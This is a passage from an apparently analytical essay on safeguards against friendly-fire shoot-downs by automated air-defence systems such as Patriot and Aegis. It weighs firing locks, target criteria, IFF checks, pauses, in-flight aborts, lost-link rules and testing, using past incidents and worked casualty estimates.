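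The warning would also have to reach the right person. The officer who gave the order to ready the launchers was at the battalion's command centre, and the launchers belonged to batteries elsewhere. Either his display would have needed to show each battery's mode, or the battery crew would have needed to see the warning and feel free to question his order.

This safeguard should cause very few missed missiles if the warning appears only when a command changes what the system can do. If it appeared before every approval, the operator would probably stop reading it. If she did keep reading it, and that took two seconds, each track would take her 17 seconds instead of 15, and in the 61-second ship example she could handle three missiles instead of four.

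The accidents show why crews need such displays, but no one has published a measurement of how many wrong shots they prevent. Hawley writes that most guidance on combining people and automation consists of rules of thumb, so developers have to try prototypes with expert operators. A simple test would be to freeze a simulator and ask each operator what would happen if the launchers became ready. If several got it wrong, the display would need more work.

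#### A separate lock

A physical firing lock prevents a launch even if the software commands one. Aegis has such a switch. Patriot's launcher standby setting was meant to do the same in 2003, but it failed because one order both prepared the launchers and released the shot. A lock should have no other purpose, so that nobody can disengage it while meaning to do something else.

A lock protects aircraft mainly when no attack is under way, because the crew has to release it during a raid to intercept anything. It also cannot stop a person who has decided to fire. The captain of USS Vincennes, for example, turned a key to allow the launch that destroyed Iran Air 655.

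The strictest safeguard is to withdraw a unit's permission to fire, as the Air Force did with Patriot after the second shoot-down of 2003. Hawley writes that Patriot units made no further launches in that campaign and that, "luckily", no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction led to no deaths. But a single missile that went unintercepted and was as deadly as the Scud that hit Dhahran in 1991 would have killed 28 people, as many as 14 two-seat jets carry.

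A manual lock is also less useful if nobody is near the weapon. Scharre notes that when the 2023 directive extended the exemption from senior review to cover networked defence, it dropped a requirement for people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. If a remote lock on such a weapon stays open when the network fails, nobody can stop the weapon, but if it closes, an enemy can disarm the defence by jamming the network.

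### Checking what the track is

Narrower classification criteria produce fewer false alarms but may exclude real missiles. Suppose that 10 missiles arrive while 1,000 friendly aircraft are in the air, and that every shot hits. The system can use either of two sets of criteria:

| | Broad criteria | Narrow criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles recognised | 95% | 90% |
| Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | 0.1% | 0.01% |
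| Missiles missed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Friendly aircraft hit | 1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths if the aircraft are two-seat jets | 22 | 40 |
| Deaths if the aircraft are airliners | 310 | 69 |

The broad criteria are better if all the friendly aircraft are jets, and the narrow criteria are much better if the friendly aircraft are airliners. A manufacturer cannot choose one best set of criteria for every customer, because it does not know which other aircraft will be flying.

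Narrowing the criteria sometimes has almost no downside. After the Tornado shoot-down, the British board proposed that Patriot's criteria exclude weapons that Iraq did not have. That change would cause no missed attacks if the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was right.

#### A second source

An independent check helps when the label is wrong, because it uses different information. It might be an IFF reply, a position report over a data link, or a call to the controller of a returning aircraft. But IFF can confirm only friends, so a crew that had to prove hostility by IFF before firing could never fire at a missile.

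On USS Gettysburg, IFF and the Link 16 data network were both unreliable. The IFF faults were intermittent, and TWZ reports that the equipment sometimes displayed old data or failed to match its data with other tracking data. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. A display could reduce this danger by showing "IFF faulty" instead of just showing no reply from a track. A rule that every outgoing watch tells the next one what is broken could also help.

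A crew that knows about a fault must still decide whether to fire. In the earlier IFF example, a track with no reply had an 85% chance of being a missile when the equipment worked and an 18% chance when it was faulty. Even 18% is above the 5% threshold for a two-seat jet, so under the formula, Gettysburg's captain should have fired if he could learn nothing more. If he had time, the better choice was to check with the carrier.

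Besides correcting faults in Aegis, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the shoot-down, according to TWZ. In combat, the main drawback of a second check is the time it takes. If it adds five seconds to a 15-second decision, the operator in the ship example can handle three missiles instead of four. A computer can challenge many tracks much faster, but then the operator has to rely on it to detect faults in its own equipment.

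### Limiting the damage after the first shot

#### A pause after several shots

A system could be required to stop after a set number of engagements and wait for a person to confirm that it should continue, much as a circuit breaker pauses trading on a stock market. This would limit the damage if a software fault made the system label a whole group of friendly aircraft as missiles. No fielded air-defence weapon is publicly known to have such a limit.

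In the ship example, a system that launches every five seconds can engage 13 missiles before the last useful moment, 61 seconds after detection. If it has to stop after every fourth launch and the operator takes 10 seconds to confirm, it can engage only nine. The pauses let no missiles through in a raid of nine or fewer, but they let four through in a raid of 13.

Designers should base the limit on the number of targets rather than interceptors, because a Patriot battery may fire two interceptors at one track. An enemy who knew the limit could still use it up by sending four cheap drones ahead of the real missiles. The operator might also confirm without thinking.

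#### Abort in flight

Patriot crews can abort a missile in flight, but nobody did so in time to save the F/A-18 in 2003.

The U.S. Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. Seck reports that by the time commanders recognised the danger from Gettysburg, it was too late for the word to prevent the loss. A more useful design might combine the warning with a single control that aborts every missile in flight, which any member of the watch could use without asking permission. The system would need to authenticate the warning, or an enemy could protect its own missiles by broadcasting the word.

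Launching early makes a mistaken abort less dangerous to the ship, because the operator may still have time to launch again, although every abort uses up an interceptor. Suppose the ship launches as soon as it detects a track, and the operator aborts after 20 seconds. Ten seconds later she learns that the track was a missile. She still has 31 seconds to launch another interceptor that can stop the missile before it comes within 5 km. If the ship had waited until the last useful moment to launch, aborting would have left her no second chance to stop the missile before that point.

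### Holding fire when the link fails

A weapon that holds fire after losing contact with its operator cannot attack something the operator would have spared. The lost-link clause in the 2012 directive also covered "degraded" communications, which is sensible because a poor connection can mislead an operator who thinks he is still in control. If the video arrives three seconds late and a drone is flying at 40 metres per second, the drone is 120 metres ahead of where he sees it.

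Without that clause, the 2023 directive relies on its general rule that a weapon must stop or request input from the operator if it cannot stay within the intended limits. A drone without a link cannot send that request, so it must stop if it cannot stay within those limits. But if a commander intended it to search the area by itself, it can continue, subject to any review the weapon needs.

Holding fire usually has less serious consequences for an attacking drone than for a defensive battery. A commander can often send another drone if the first turns back, although heavy jamming could make nearly every drone turn back. When a battery holds fire, an incoming missile may hit the people the battery protects.

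By Iran's account, the operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 had lost communication with his superiors and fired without permission. If the launcher had been locked by default until they sent a release code, the 176 people on board would have survived. With 40 people at risk on the ground, firing would have been justified only if the probability that the target was a missile exceeded 176/216, or 81%. Holding fire would therefore have been right unless he had strong evidence of a missile.

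The same launcher could not have stopped a real cruise missile during the communications failure. A default that gives up less protection would require approval for anything that might be an aircraft, but let a cut-off battery fire at ballistic missiles. This would still have saved flight 752, because the operator thought he was firing at a cruise missile, not a ballistic one. But it would fail if the system labelled an airliner as a ballistic missile.

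### Crews and realistic tests

Most of these safeguards rely on a person who understands the system. Hawley places current weapons in the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where they are not reliable enough to work without people but leave people poorly prepared to step in. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the automation.

That requires different training from the drills Patriot crews practised before 2003. Hawley and colleagues separate routine expertise, which is enough while things work normally, from the adaptive expertise crews need when automation fails. Crews can develop adaptive expertise only after mastering routine expertise. The researchers named three obstacles in the Army: too little time in training and in the job, poor training methods, and soldiers who lacked the motivation to become air-defence professionals.

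Better training costs money and keeps soldiers in the same job for longer. If it teaches crews only to doubt the machine, they may hold it back in a saturation attack and fail to intercept real missiles. Exercises should therefore include real missiles that look suspicious and friendly aircraft that look like missiles, and instructors should count both kinds of mistake.

Two operators working separately can check twice as many tracks as one, and a colleague can challenge a bad decision. A Navy statement quoted by Janes listed a "lack of forceful backup" on Gettysburg among the causes of the shoot-down. The captain already had a team, so adding people would not by itself have fixed that; somebody also has to know that objecting is part of the job.

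#### How much testing is enough

Testing cannot easily prove that wrong shots are rare. Patriot shot down one friendly jet for every 20,500 coalition sorties in 2003. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than one in 20,500, the Army would have had to test Patriot on about 61,000 friendly aircraft without a wrong shot, one and a half times the number of sorties in the whole campaign. This assumes that each aircraft in the test gave Patriot one chance to make a wrong shot.

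Simulation can supply those numbers, but only for situations somebody has thought to simulate. Looking for wrong labels in difficult cases is more practical. Hawley thinks human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but bad at predicting when or how often, so their predictions are a good source of test cases.

Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against enemies who use countermeasures. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can also order tests of each new "operating state" (the system's status). Such tests should cover combinations like automatic mode with launchers on standby, but in 2003 commanders introduced that combination during a war, between one shoot-down and the next. A short rehearsal with a simulated missile could have revealed that making the launchers ready would fire them.

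The requirements became softer in one respect. Scharre notes that under the 2012 text, tests and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording more accurately reflects what tests can establish, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. Scharre welcomes another new provision, which requires officials to develop minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

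Developers also need to test early enough to change the design. *Machine Failing* recommends replacing the waterfall method with repeated cycles in which developers build and test the system with the people who will use it. This can delay a weapon that crews need now.

### Which safeguards exist, and which fail together

| Safeguard | Status | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit by target type | Fielded on Patriot | A wrong label |
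| Limits on area and time | Required by U.S. policy, within limits that commanders choose | Wrong position data, or limits set too wide |
| Automatic mode that expires | Proposed | Renewal out of habit |
| Display of what a command will do | Required by U.S. policy; effect not public | An overloaded operator |
| Separate firing lock | Fielded on Aegis | A crew that has unlocked it for a raid |
| Narrower criteria | Recommended after the Tornado; current Patriot criteria not public | A new type of missile, or an aircraft that still fits |
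| IFF and data links | Fielded | Faulty equipment or lost communications |
| Pause after several shots | Proposed | An operator who confirms without checking |
| Abort in flight | Fielded on Patriot | An overloaded operator or lost communications |
| Holding fire after a lost link | Depends on the weapon | A commander who allows it to search alone |
| Longer training and realistic tests | Partly adopted | A situation that nobody anticipated |

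A single fault can defeat several safeguards. A limit on target type does not protect an aircraft mislabelled as a permitted target, and the operator may believe the label and confirm the attack even after a pause. A communications failure can disable the data link, the order to abort and the remote lock. An error in position can defeat an area limit and make an airliner appear to be attacking, as happened in Tehran when a launcher was misaligned.

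Suppose three safeguards each stop 80% of wrong shots. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong shots get past all three. Now suppose all three depend on one operator, and 10% of wrong shots occur when she is too busy to use any of them. Each safeguard can still stop 80% overall, but at least 10% of wrong shots get through. A fourth safeguard that depends on her would not stop those shots. A better addition would be one that works without her, such as an area limit.

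### A raid beneath an air corridor

Suppose 12 missiles approach a group of ships at once, and each one that gets through kills 40 people. Ten of the missiles skim the sea, and two dive from above through an air corridor. Sixteen airliners, each with 290 people aboard, are within range. Twelve are high in the corridor, and four are low, near an airport.

The system recognises 95% of missiles, labels 1% of airliners as missiles, and launches every five seconds. Every interceptor hits. The crew has the usual 61 seconds, and the operator takes 15 seconds to check a track and always judges it correctly. Three safeguards are available:

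- An area limit allows automatic fire only at low altitude. The operator has to approve any shot in the corridor.
- A transponder check prevents automatic fire at anything that gives a valid reply, and works for 95% of airliners.
- A pause after every fourth automatic launch lasts 10 seconds while the operator confirms.

The average results, adding one safeguard at a time, are:

| Setting | Missiles missed | Airliners hit | Deaths |
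|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | 8 | 0 | 320 |
| Automatic, no safeguards | 0.6 | 0.16 | 70 |
| With the area limit | 0.6 | 0.04 | 36 |
| With the transponder check as well | 0.6 | 0.002 | 25 |
| With the pause as well | 1.2 | 0.002 | 49 |

The area limit does not weaken the defence here because only two missiles come through the corridor, and the operator has time to check both. Even in the corridor, a track labelled as a missile is 94% likely to be one, which is above the 88% threshold for an airliner. Automatic fire there would therefore be better than ignoring those tracks, but a 15-second check is better than either.

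The pause makes the result worse. If the system recognises all ten low missiles, the pause leaves it time to engage only nine, and the tenth kills 40 people. The pause would be worth having only as protection against a fault that affected many airliners at once. Suppose such a fault would make the system fire at all four low airliners, and the pause would save two of them, with 580 people aboard. The pause is worth having if the chance of the fault during the raid is above about 4%. A five-second pause would let no extra missiles through in this raid, but it would give the operator too little time to check anything.

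The enemy could also exploit the area limit. If eight of the 12 missiles came through the corridor instead of two, the operator could approve shots at only four of them. With the first two safeguards in place, about 169 people would die on average, more than twice as many as with no safeguards. The commander would need more operators, or permission to lift the limit during the raid.

Closing the corridor and the airport before the attack would work better than any of these settings. With no airliners in range, the system could fire automatically everywhere, and the average toll would be 24 deaths, all from missiles the system failed to recognise. But someone would have to order the closure early enough for the airliners to leave, perhaps on a warning that turned out to be false.
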